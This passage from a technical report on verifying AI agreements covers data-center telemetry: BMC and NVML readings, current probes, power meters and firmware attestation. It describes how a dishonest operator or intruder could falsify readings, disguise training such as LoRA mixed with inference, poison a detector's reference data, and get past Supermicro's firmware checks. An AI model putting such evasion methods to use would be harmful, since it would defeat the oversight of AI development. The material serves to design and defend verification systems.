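Technicians working beside the machines could also expose false readings, because they can hear the fans, feel the hot air and connect a portable meter. An honest operator's staff have practical reasons to investigate a mismatch, since a circuit that appears half empty on the dashboard may have no room for another server. An intruder would therefore have to deceive them as well as the verifier. A dishonest prover could tell its staff to ignore the mismatch, but then more people would know about it, and any of them might tell the verifier.

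## Metrics that reach a verifier by other routes

An intruder who controls every BMC in a fleet can falsify the readings that pass through the BMCs. A verifier may also have readings that come through the host, the network equipment or the building's electrical meters. The table shows the usual route of eight metrics and what an intruder would need, besides control of the BMCs' firmware, to falsify each one.

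| Metric | Sensor | Normal route | Is the BMC on it? | What else an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | Sensor at the server's power input or in its power supplies | BMC, then fleet manager | Yes | Nothing |
| Temperature | Sensors on the board and inside the chips | BMC, then fleet manager; chip temperatures may also go through the host | Yes | Nothing for the BMC's copy; control of the host for any second copy |
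| Fan speed | Revolution counter in each fan | BMC, then fleet manager | Yes | Nothing |
| GPU utilization | Activity counters in the GPU | NVML on the host, then monitoring software | No | Control of the host |
| GPU power | Sensor on the GPU's board | NVML on the host; in some servers, also the BMC | Only on the second route | Control of the host |
| Network traffic | Counters in switches and network cards | Operating system of the switch or host, then monitoring software | No | Control of the switches and hosts |
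| Rack power | Meters in the power shelves or power strips | The shelf's or strip's own controller, then fleet manager | No | Control of those controllers |
| Building power | Meters on the main switchboards or the utility's supply line | Building-management system or utility company | No | Control of that system, or physical access to the meter |

The last column assumes the intruder has not also taken over the fleet manager, which could rewrite any of these metrics it collects.

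### GPU readings and the host

A monitoring program on the host can read GPU metrics through NVML, NVIDIA's in-band library. The GPU's driver fetches each value, and the program passes it on. The BMC is not involved, so altered BMC firmware cannot change an NVML reading directly.

However, on many servers, an intruder who controls the BMC can also take control of the host. They could use the BMC's remote keyboard and screen, boot the host from another disk image or, on some boards, use the main processor's debugging functions.

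This extra step can fail or attract attention. The remote screen may show only a login prompt, and disk encryption can keep an intruder out of the installed system. Starting from another disk image requires a restart, which would interrupt any job running on that server. To falsify NVML readings across the 28-rack fleet, an intruder would have to get into 504 hosts, although they could wait for planned maintenance, when staff expect restarts.

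According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), someone with privileged access to the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and even NVIDIA's H100 has no built-in sealed log of how its owner has used it. An intruder who gained that access could easily falsify the readings. A dishonest prover already has it on its own hosts, so it can falsify NVML readings without touching a BMC.

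Monfared and colleagues propose measuring GPU use without relying on the counters. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and times the answer. A GPU that is busy with something else should answer late. Another test uses timing to check whether data is in the GPU's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer. The researchers describe the results as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs, and the puzzles take computing time and electricity away from the operator's work. An operator with spare GPUs of the same model might also answer on an idle one while another did the hidden work, unless the verifier challenged all of them at once.

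### Recognizing training from NVML readings

If NVML readings are genuine, they reveal a lot about what a GPU is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program could use them to recognize AI training. Once a second, they recorded nine signals:

- GPU utilization and memory utilization
- the amount of memory in use
- power and temperature
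- the clock speeds of the processor cores and the memory
- the rates at which data enters and leaves the GPU over PCI Express

The researchers collected these signals during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference (using a trained model), and other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of them, the researchers disguised training as something else. They built a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new ones, and gave it 30 seconds of readings at a time. Across all the runs, it correctly determined whether a GPU was training 98.2% of the time.

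The classifier also misclassified other work as training in about 3% of cases. If 2,000 GPUs were all running permitted inference, that rate would produce about 60 false alarms every 30 seconds. A verifier would have to look for GPUs that the classifier flagged repeatedly.

The disguises became more sophisticated over five rounds. Early ones slowed the GPU's clock or added idle time, and later ones mixed small amounts of training into a lot of inference. In the last round, the evader could search the classifier's inner workings for weaknesses. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari left each family out of the training examples in turn, then tested on that family. Average accuracy across all 20 families was 92.2%, but detection fell to between 43% and 87% against the last round's attacks.

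The disguise that was hardest to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Its updates are brief, so they are easier to mask with inference. The classifier detected every case after training on examples of this disguise, but a verifier can't assume it has seen a prover's method before.

Training spread over several GPUs was easier to recognize. The method detected at least 99.6% of it, even when the disguise was unfamiliar. The GPUs must keep exchanging data, which leaves additional traces. But the largest test used eight GPUs in one machine, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a cluster of thousands.

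All these results assume that nobody has tampered with the counters or the channel that carries them to the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari say that when a prover runs its own hardware, guaranteeing this would require protections in the hardware itself, because someone who controls the software could return forged values. The 98.2% figure therefore measures how informative genuine readings are, not how often a verifier would catch a prover that falsified them.

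The researchers also compared NVML with a smart plug that measured the total power of one desktop computer. Across 13 ordinary workloads, the plug measured 0.97 W for each watt that NVML reported, plus about 76 W for the rest of the computer. Individual readings typically differed from this relationship by about 38 W.

The plug's readings also included the CPU's power draw, which NVML could not measure. Several disguises made the CPU work hard, which raised the gap between the plug and NVML readings from 68–80 W to 180–230 W. A verifier with both readings would have had a reason to investigate, even if the GPU's own signals showed nothing suspicious. The comparison used a single desktop, and in a data center the outside meter would also need protection from the prover.

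### Different routes and different owners

The prover may still control a reading that bypasses the BMC. *Green 500* (Richart, Paolini and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss university EPFL measured the power of its Kuma cluster, which has 336 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in its main section. A power distribution unit in each rack, similar to a power strip with a built-in meter, sampled the current 4,000 times a second and produced a power reading every second. Software collected the readings over the network and stored them in a database. The readings did not pass through a BMC, but the university ran the meters, the network and the database.

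Metrics that travel by separate routes can also be combined later. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, had 4,626 servers, each with a BMC that sent out power and temperature readings. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) explains that 16 service computers received these readings, each from up to 288 BMCs. The laboratory's telemetry system then combined them with electrical and cooling data from the building. This was useful for managing the cooling, but an intruder who could alter the combined data would not have needed to attack the two routes separately.

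A second route protects against an intruder who has taken over only the first, but not against a dishonest prover that administers both. To guard against such a prover, the verifier needs a sensor that the prover does not control, and the prover owns most of the sensors in the table.

The main exception is the electricity company's billing meter. A private data center would find it hard to alter the meter, and the electricity company has its own reasons to keep it accurate. Its readings are weaker evidence if the prover is a state that also controls the electricity company, or if the data center generates some of its own power. The meter also measures the whole site, so it cannot show which racks were busy.

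### A current probe that the verifier owns

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a sensor that a verifier could own. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. The probe picks up the magnetic field produced by the changing current, so it needs no software on the host and no support from the GPU.

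The study's 930 five-second recordings covered 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Its classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, the step that changes the model's parameters. Much of this step is spent moving data in and out of memory, so the current briefly drops.

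| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Nine NVML signals | Current in the GPU's supply cables |
| Who would control the sensor | Prover | Verifier |
| GPUs tested | Nine models | One H200 |
| Measurements per second | 1 | 10 million |
| Accuracy | 98.2% for training or not training | 97% for training, inference or non-AI work |
| Detection of the hardest unfamiliar disguise | 43% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |

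The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the two classifiers performed different classification tasks on different sets of workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as the NVML classifier's average accuracy on workloads disguised in unfamiliar ways, but the original figure for that test is 92.2%.

LoRA mixed with inference was again the hardest disguise to detect. The extra rule looked for the brief drop in current during the optimizer update. For each of the other three disguises, a classifier trained on the remaining ones detected it at least 99% of the time. All four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full-model training.

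Someone has to install a probe on each GPU and protect it from tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would need to monitor the site continuously. The amount of data may be less of a problem, since the classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements. The probe also detects only changes in current, not a steady flow, so it can help identify a program but can't confirm a power reading of 700 W from NVML.

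A verifier could use the same kind of probe to check whether a GPU was doing only what the prover had declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work on one H200 and built a detector that flagged anything unlike it. The recordings included no training, but the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 2,000 GPUs would produce about 230 false alarms an hour, so a large site would need a much lower rate or a quick way to check each alarm.

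The prover could still interfere with this method without touching the probe, because it runs the work that the verifier records as a reference. Kimpson used 340 five-second samples of permitted work to set the detector's alarm threshold. When he added 18 samples of training (90 seconds), the detector missed all of one kind of hidden training and raised no additional alarms. It still caught nearly all undisguised training, so testing it with that did not expose the problem. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the reference recording as carefully as the probe.

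### How closely server readings match building meters

A verifier can look for false BMC readings by comparing the total server power that BMCs report with the reading from an outside meter. The comparison is only useful if the two normally agree, and measurements from supercomputers suggest that they can differ by more than 10% without any tampering.

On Summit, Shin and colleagues added up the power readings from the servers' BMCs and compared the totals with meters on the main switchboards that supplied the servers. The two differed by 11% on average, and the BMC total was usually higher, by about 129 kW per switchboard. Wiring losses would have made the meter readings higher instead, so some of the instruments were probably inaccurate or the two measurements did not cover exactly the same equipment. The researchers suspected an outside influence on the switchboard measurements but did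 not identify it.

The two measurements rose and fell together by the same amounts, so the gap between them was fairly steady. A verifier could therefore have measured the gap once and corrected for it. If the servers' total was normally 11% above the meter's reading and then fell to 5% above it, the change would be suspicious even though the two figures were closer.

This correction has the same weakness as Kimpson's reference recording. If a prover's BMCs were already hiding 2 MW of computing when the verifier measured the normal gap, the verifier would treat those 2 MW as part of the gap and subtract them from every later comparison. To avoid this, the verifier would need to measure the gap while it knew what the machines were doing, for example with every server idle and then with every server running a test program.

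A correction from one site may not apply at another. On Sierra, a supercomputer with similar IBM servers, the meters at the wall read higher than the servers' own sensors. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) attributes the gap to power-supply and other losses of 15%, plus about 15 W per server for network switches. The researchers had to install another meter on one rack's switches to separate the two causes.

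EPFL's measurements of its Kuma cluster show how hard it is to compare two instruments fairly. With the GPUs limited to 700 W each, the rack units measured an average of 274.4 kW during a benchmark test. In a later test at the same limit, separate meters on the power rails above the racks measured 291.9 kW, about 6% more. Richart and colleagues explain that the rail meters also covered cooling fans and the network of an extension to the cluster, and that the software processing the rack data introduced noise. Between the tests, the university had also updated the cluster's software, and the supplier had replaced faulty heat-conducting pads that had slowed some of the GPUs. The 6% difference therefore doesn't measure either instrument's error.

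The timing of readings causes further errors. Each Summit server measured its power for 500 microseconds once a second, so it missed 99.95% of each second. The system timestamped a reading only when it reached the collection point, which was 2.5 seconds after the measurement on average and 5 seconds at most. Shin and colleagues reduced these errors by averaging over 10 seconds. At EPFL, the rail meters had no network connection to set their clocks, and two of them were about two seconds behind the others. The team corrected this afterwards by matching small variations in the frequency of the electricity supply, which were the same on every rail. A verifier could use this technique to align readings from its own meters without connecting them to the prover's network.

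GPU power readings have similar problems. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found no published accuracy figure for the energy counter in NVIDIA's A100 GPU. They used a tolerance of ±5%, which NVIDIA documents for the power readings of two much older generations. They also cite other researchers' measurements, which found that the power reading updates about every 100 milliseconds. A program that reads it once a second would miss about nine updates in ten. If a job alternated between high and low power, the recorded average could be too high or too low, depending on when the program took its readings.

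### What a small discrepancy could hide

In a large data center, even a small percentage error could conceal many chips. If a site draws 100 MW and the verifier cannot explain 2% of it, the unexplained 2 MW is enough to power about 1,400 accelerators (GPUs or similar AI chips), assuming 1.4 kW each.

| Unexplained share of 100 MW | Power | Accelerators at 1.4 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 MW | about 700 |
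| 2% | 2 MW | about 1,400 |
| 5% | 5 MW | about 3,600 |
| 11% | 11 MW | about 7,900 |

The last row uses Summit's average discrepancy and assumes that the verifier does not correct for it. These numbers are somewhat too high, because accelerators also need main processors, switches and cooling. At 120 kW for a rack of 72 GPUs, each GPU accounts for about 1.7 kW, so 2 MW would power about 1,200 GPUs.

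Over 90 days, 1,400 accelerators would provide about 3 million accelerator-hours. Baker and colleagues were concerned with thousands of chips running for several months, so an unexplained 2% at one site comes close to the scale they wanted to detect. Several sites with the same discrepancy could together exceed it.

Metering each rack separately would make it harder to hide computing. A 100 MW site can power about 830 racks of 120 kW each, and 2% of one rack's power is 2.4 kW, less than two accelerators use. To keep every rack within 2%, a prover would have to spread its hidden work across the whole site. Training across hundreds of racks would require a lot of communication between them, which a verifier might notice if it had its own record of network traffic.

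### What a perfect power meter would miss

Even an exact power reading leaves uncertainty about how much computing took place, because the energy per calculation can vary. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation on A100 GPUs, depending mostly on the numbers involved, since some make more transistors switch than others. The lowest-energy operation they could hide used 8-bit numbers and took about 0.51 picojoules.

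Suppose a prover declares 16-bit work, and the verifier has to allow 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the prover chooses input values that use only 1.10 picojoules per operation, it saves 1.09 picojoules on each, enough to run two hidden operations while the total energy still matches the declaration. The amount of hidden work also depends on how much time the declared work leaves free on the chip.

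In the worst case, the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the declared work the GPU could have done in the whole period. The ratio can exceed 1 because the A100 can do 8-bit operations at twice the rate of 16-bit ones. This deliberately pessimistic calculation combines the most favorable conditions for the prover, which may not be possible all at once, and counts hidden multiplications by zero, which achieve nothing. Hidden operations from a real language model needed about five times as much energy as these multiplications.

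The researchers also tried the deception on a GPU. They hid work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity while matching the energy use of an honest run. A verifier could reduce the theoretical maximum to 5.9% by running the declared work itself and making several assumptions, including what kind of work the prover would hide. But it would also need to know the GPU's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method of observing this independently is ready for use.

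EPFL's tests suggest a simpler way to save energy. Lowering each GPU's power limit from 700 W to 450 W made the benchmark run 11% slower but cut its energy use by about 20%, so the GPUs did about 26% more calculation per unit of energy. A prover that claimed to run its GPUs at full power could secretly limit them and use the saved energy for undeclared work, if it had enough spare machine time. The saving would differ for AI workloads, since the benchmark solves a large set of equations.

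A meter that samples quickly enough might help identify the type of work. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a meter for a whole facility could detect this cycle if it sampled at least twice a second and averaged over no more than half a second. Other programs with a similar cycle would also raise an alarm. The researchers have not yet tested the method on measurements from a real data center. BMC readings taken once every 10 seconds would be too slow for it.

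## What attestation of the controller's firmware proves

iLOBleed, the implant in HPE's controllers, displayed a false firmware version. Attestation can provide better evidence of what a controller is running. The device signs a statement of which firmware it loaded, and a remote party compares the statement with a list of approved versions. A verifier could use attestation to check that every BMC in a fleet had started approved firmware, but would still need other evidence that the power and temperature readings were correct.

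### From power-on to a signed answer

The checks start from the root of trust, which everyone has to assume works correctly. In a BMC, it typically includes a program fixed permanently in the chip (the boot ROM) and a secret number unique to that chip. OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, a specification from an open-source firmware project, describes the process in detail. The main steps are:

1. The BMC gets power and runs the boot ROM, which nobody can update.
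2. The boot ROM measures the bootloader, the program that loads the rest of the firmware. To "measure" a program means to calculate its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The bootloader measures the main firmware before starting it, and the BMC keeps both hashes.
4. The verifier sends a request containing a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
5. The BMC puts the nonce and the hashes in one message and signs it with a key that the hardware protects.
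6. The verifier checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate for the key, and the nonce.
7. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values for approved firmware, then decides whether to accept the machine.

IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft internet standard, explains that the nonce lets the verifier confirm that a device produced its evidence for the current check. An Open Compute Project format also requires each answer to indicate whether the device is in debug mode, which can give an operator access that the device normally blocks.

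Steps 2 and 3 describe measured boot, in which each stage records the hash of the next. Many devices also use secure boot, in which each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid. Secure boot helps against intruders, but a prover that holds the signing key can sign altered firmware and pass. Measured boot would record a different hash for that firmware, so the verifier could see that it was not an approved version.

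Altered firmware might try to report the approved hash instead of its own. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, prevents this by making the device's keys depend on its code:

**S₁ = F(U, H₁) and S₂ = F(S₁, H₂)**

- **U** is the chip's unique secret.
- **H₁** and **H₂** are the hashes of the bootloader and the main firmware.
- **F** is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from its result to the secret.
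- **S₁** and **S₂** are the secrets that the two stages receive, from which the device derives their signing keys.

If someone alters the bootloader, H₁ changes, and so do S₁, S₂ and the keys. The altered bootloader can still report the approved hash, but it lacks the key that the certificate links to that hash.

In these standards, a "measurement" is normally a hash of code or settings, so a BMC that answers a request for measurements does not send temperature or power readings.

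### The standards and the servers that use them

Four standards cover most of this process for BMCs.

| Standard | Publisher | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-193 | NIST, the US standards agency | Protecting firmware from unauthorized changes, detecting changes and recovering from them |
| DICE | Trusted Computing Group, an industry association | Deriving a device's keys from its secret and its code |
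| Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) | DMTF | Messages for requesting certificates and measurements, and for opening encrypted sessions between devices |
| Caliptra | CHIPS Alliance, an open-source chip consortium | A root of trust that manufacturers can build into their chips |

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) sets out NIST's recommendations, which buyers can use when choosing equipment. The recommendations cover BMC firmware, according to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*.

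SPDM is the most established way to request the evidence. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* dates the first version to October 2019 and version 1.4 to May 2025. The protocol became an international standard in February 2026 with ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

Caliptra is a newer project, founded in 2022 by Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog (Bryankel, 2025). The version 2.1 specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, requires the chip to measure the code and configuration it starts with. Caliptra stores these measurements and signs them on request. It was originally designed for processors, network cards and drives, but version 2.0 extended it to other data-center devices, including BMCs and power supplies.

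Some parts of current AI servers support attestation. NVIDIA (2025) documents network devices that answer SPDM 1.1 requests for certificates and measurements. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says that CPUs, GPUs and network chips can prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates.

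For BMCs, much of the evidence comes from product announcements, such as ASPEED's display of the AST2700 with Caliptra. Axiado, which makes a competing server-control chip, says it demonstrated Caliptra and SPDM on platforms with AMD's Genoa and Turin processors. Another announcement, carried by Electronics Media, describes a demonstration on Inventec's version of NVIDIA's GB200 server with an Axiado chip that combines a BMC and a root of trust. Bryankel reports broad adoption of Caliptra but names no server that uses it.

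These announcements do not establish that the BMCs in production AI racks can answer an outsider's request. A verifier would have to ask the manufacturer whether each model can, and which stages of the firmware its BMC measures. Secure boot alone would not be enough. On the Argus card, for example, a security chip checks the BMC's firmware before it starts, but that check does not by itself give an outsider a signed answer.

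### What a valid answer establishes

A valid answer shows that a device with a manufacturer-certified key loaded code with particular hashes when it last started, and that the device signed the answer after receiving the verifier's request. This would have helped against iLOBleed, because the implant could not have changed a hash that the boot ROM calculated before the implant ran.

When a BMC answers an attestation request, it signs hashes recorded when it started. If it started on 1 March and received the verifier's nonce on 1 September, the September signature covers hashes from March. The nonce does not show what happened in the six months between.

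The verifier also needs to know which machine answered. A prover could forward a request meant for an altered BMC to an unaltered one elsewhere, which would return a valid answer with the correct nonce. To prevent this, the verifier could record each BMC's key during an inspection and expect 504 different keys from the 504 compute trays. The prover could still move a controller later, so inspectors might have to seal the trays or check them again.

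All of this depends on the secrets in the hardware staying secret. OpenPRoT assumes that the boot ROM has no vulnerabilities and that nobody can extract the secret from the chip. Caliptra's designers considered attackers with physical access, but excluded attacks that involve opening the chip's package. They also warn that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass detection by a root of trust on a separate chip, which is one reason they put theirs inside the chip it protects. These limits matter more for a prover, who owns the hardware and can work on it for months, than for a remote intruder.

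A failed check is harder to interpret than a successful one. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that one false alarm could condemn hardware worth millions of dollars, and that large AI clusters have almost no spare machines. If one controller in a thousand failed each round of checks for an innocent reason, the 28-rack fleet of 2,492 controllers would average two or three such failures per round. An agreement would need a procedure for investigating failures before anyone made an accusation.

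### Supermicro's firmware check, fixed three times

The code that checks firmware signatures can have flaws. Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes for one such check because outside researchers bypassed the first two.

| Date | Flaws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | Supermicro fixed a flaw, found by NVIDIA's security researchers, that let a BMC accept altered firmware |
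| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 | Binarly, a firmware-security company, published a way past that fix and a similar flaw in other products |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007 | Supermicro issued new fixes after Binarly got past the previous ones |

In each case, a BMC could accept altered firmware as if Supermicro had signed it. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), Binarly's account of the September findings, explains that someone with administrator access to the BMC could exploit the original flaw to gain lasting control of both the BMC and the host. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* adds that an attacker without that access might trick an administrator into installing the altered firmware. A dishonest prover would not need to do this, because it already has administrator access.

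The findings also affected Supermicro's root-of-trust feature. Ivanov tested CVE-2025-6198 on the X13SEM-F, which Supermicro advertises as having this feature. The board checked the bootloader as intended when it started, but it did not check the code that ran next, so it ran an altered operating system kernel. Ivanov did not report extracting a key or changing the boot ROM.

Ivanov had earlier reported that parts of Supermicro's start-up checks accepted test keys, which manufacturers use during development. Supermicro replied that additional code checked the firmware with its production keys. CVE-2025-6198 was a flaw in that additional check, so it could not reliably make up for the earlier checks' acceptance of test keys.

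Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for the September flaws rates both at 7.2 out of 10. It lists 98 products for CVE-2025-6198 and 33 for CVE-2025-7937, with some on both lists, and tells owners to update the BMC's firmware. The company knew of no malicious use. MITRE's record for CVE-2025-6198, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), includes a CISA assessment that also found no exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total.

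In *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), Binarly reported that it had also bypassed the next fixes, and that altered code ran on the X13SEM-F whether or not the root-of-trust feature was on. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for this round lists new firmware, including version 01.08.08 for the X12STW-F and 01.06.10 for the X13SEM-F. Ivanov examined both versions and concluded that they fixed the problem and blocked downgrades.

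He was still concerned that Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, a step he recommended as an extra precaution. He was also concerned that an intruder with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass the new check on the X13SEM-F, because Supermicro had put it in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the isolated environment that ran the original check.

Ivanov tested how the boards installed and started firmware, not how they answered attestation requests, so his results do not show what a verifier would have received. If the answer covered only the bootloader, the altered X13SEM-F would have given the same answer as a clean board, but if the genuine bootloader had also measured the kernel, the verifier would have received a hash that did not match the expected one. A verifier therefore needs measurements of all the code that handles readings, and a label such as "root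 of trust" on a product page does not guarantee that the board provides them.

### Approved firmware can have flaws

Attestation can confirm that a BMC loaded the manufacturer's genuine firmware, but not that the firmware is secure. For example, the login bypass CVE-2024-54085 was in firmware that AMI itself had issued. A BMC running that version could have passed attestation for as long as the version stayed on the approved list.

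Once somebody finds a flaw in the firmware, attestation helps the operator remove it. The verifier can drop the old version from its list of accepted firmware or require a minimum security version number. If 484 of the fleet's 504 host BMCs then report the new firmware, the operator knows which 20 still need it. The Trusted Computing Group considers this one of attestation's main benefits, especially when the flaw could make a device misreport its own state.

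The best protection against undiscovered flaws is to have outsiders examine the firmware before approving it. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only when it refers to something real, such as audited code. It suggests that one audit could serve all of a supplier's customers, which would also suit an agreement between states.

An audit reduces the risk but cannot eliminate it. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for another flaw credits security staff at CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. An intruder with administrator privileges could use the flaw to run their own commands on the BMC, and might permanently compromise it. The bulletin lists 23 boards. For those also in the January 2026 bulletin, the new fix has a higher version number than January's, so installing January's update may not have removed this flaw.

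### The firmware may change after it starts

An intruder who breaks into a running BMC can change the program in its working memory without changing the hashes that the BMC recorded at start-up. The BMC would still give valid responses to attestation requests while sending false readings.

Caliptra limits the damage by keeping its most important secrets in a part of the chip that software can't read. An intruder can't copy those secrets to another machine, but may still be able to request signatures while controlling the BMC. SPDM lets a device send an alert when a measurement changes, but this helps only if something measures the firmware again while it is running.

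The verifier could also require the BMC to restart just before it answers. A restart clears changes in working memory, and a change to the stored firmware would appear in the new hashes if the measurements covered the altered part. A BMC can normally restart without stopping the host, so the operator would lose some readings but no computing time. If each restart took five minutes and all 504 host BMCs restarted once a week, the operator would lose 42 of about 84,700 hours of readings, or 0.05%.

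Attestation works better against intruders than against a dishonest operator, who could alter the program again after every check. Random restarts would only make this more work. To prevent it, the verifier would have to approve only firmware that gives the operator no way to run its own code on the BMC, and rely on auditors to confirm this. Operators might object, because they use that access to diagnose faults.

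### A genuine BMC can report a false value

A BMC with unaltered firmware can still pass on a false value from a sensor, from another controller such as the HMC, or from software that used a permitted interface to set sensor values.

Attestation can cover some of these sources. Caliptra measures configuration as well as code, so a signed response could show whether a sensor override was on. The verifier would need to choose carefully which settings to include, because measuring every fan threshold and power limit would mean that ordinary maintenance changed the hash and caused constant false alarms. The list could be limited to settings that change how the BMC obtains, scales or reports a reading.

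Other controllers can provide their own attestations. OpenPRoT can request evidence from devices such as network cards, storage controllers and accelerators, and compare it with reference values inside the server. In a GB200 tray, a similar arrangement could check the HMC's firmware before the host BMC accepted its GPU readings. A simple temperature sensor, however, can't be attested because it has no firmware to measure and no key.

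Attestation is even less useful against a power cap, because both the firmware and the reading can be genuine. The remedy is still to measure for longer.

### One side may distrust the owner of the key

The verifier accepts a BMC's signature because the manufacturer has certified the signing key. A manufacturer that secretly helped the prover could certify a key for a device that signs any hash it is told to. The Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely when the manufacturer and the cloud company have separate owners, but cloud companies increasingly design their own chips. It also concludes that an unexplained hash would provide no meaningful protection if a state compelled a cloud company to run compromised software.

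Rival states may find the SPDM protocol easier to accept than the keys. SPDM's contributors include Alibaba as well as NVIDIA, Google and Intel, and the protocol supports SM2, a Chinese signature standard. Caliptra's governance is less international. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a committee of the four founding companies, all American, decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote.

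Caliptra's open design partly addresses this. Anyone can inspect the chip's logic and firmware, and Bryankel says outside firms check the design mathematically and that the project publishes its test results. Testing continues for version 2.2, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists a conference talk on it in October. A Chinese verifier could use this material to look for a backdoor in the design without relying on an American company's assurance.

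The verifier would still need to know that the factory built the published design. Caliptra's specification leaves the physical layout and the security of the manufacturing process to others. Inspectors from both sides could choose chips at random and take them apart, but this would destroy those chips and provide only statistical evidence about the rest. If a tenth of the chips were altered and inspectors could always recognize an altered one, a random sample of 29 would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

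The two states could also share control over firmware approval. Caliptra can require signatures from both the manufacturer and the device's owner. A similar rule could require a signature from each state, so that neither could install a new version alone. A public log of approved versions would make it harder for one state to introduce a malicious version and hide it later, although the Trusted Computing Group points out that such a log does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

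### Three protections for trustworthy readings

A cloud company can collect genuine GPU readings from a customer's job because the customer does not control the host's operating system. Rahman and Tajdari say that when the prover operates its own hardware, a working system to detect AI training would need three hardware-backed protections. They were writing about NVML readings, but BMC readings need the same protections.

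| Protection | What it requires | How far BMC telemetry meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant read path | Nobody can change a value between the sensor and the monitoring program | Weakly: secure boot can protect the BMC's firmware, but the check bytes on a board's bus catch only accidental errors |
| Authenticated channel | A hardware-protected key signs the readings, with a nonce against replay | Partly: HTTPS protects readings in transit, but the stored values normally have no signature |
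| Attested monitoring software | The verifier can confirm which program collects and analyzes the readings | Partly: the standards cover the BMC's firmware, but the fleet manager needs its own attestation |

SPDM could strengthen the read path, because two devices can use it to open an encrypted session. A power supply that supported SPDM could send its readings to the BMC over such a session, and nobody on the board's bus could alter them unnoticed. The BMC would still have to decrypt the readings and pass them on, so the session would not protect them from a compromised BMC.

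Signing the readings would not require much extra work from the BMCs. If each of the 504 trays signed one report a minute, the fleet would produce about 726,000 signatures a day. Signing one batch per hour would cut this to 12,096. The verifier could send a new nonce for each batch to detect old batches, and require consecutive numbers on the readings to detect missing ones. Each BMC's key would have to stay in protected hardware, and the verifier would need a current attestation of the firmware that prepared the batch.

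The third protection has to extend beyond the BMC because a program that analyzes the readings could label every job as permitted. Rahman and Tajdari would attest the whole monitoring program, including its classifier. If the verifier ran the analysis on its own computers, it would need to attest only the software that collects and sends the data.

Aarne describes existing attestation tools as a patchwork and proposes extending them into a system that covers a whole data center. This system would also include tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check, which might help detect a prover that moved a controller or opened a tray. Aarne says this would take research and precise standards, since governments cannot require or agree on a system that nobody has specified.

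Caliptra's extension to power supplies could eventually let a supply sign its own power readings before they reach the BMC. The current specification describes signing measurements of code and configuration, so manufacturers would still have to agree on a format for signed power readings and write the firmware to produce them.

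## Does one compromised management plane defeat verification?

The argument that one compromise could defeat the verification of an AI agreement has four premises:

1. The verifier relies on host-reported metrics.
2. Those metrics share one management plane.
3. An adversary can control that management plane across the whole fleet.
4. The deception stays hidden long enough to matter.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. They come closest to being true when the verifier has only the operator's own readings and the operator is cheating. The main proposals for agreements between rival states avoid this dependence by giving the verifier separate instruments, but engineers have yet to build or test many of those instruments.

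### Do verification proposals rely on host-reported metrics?

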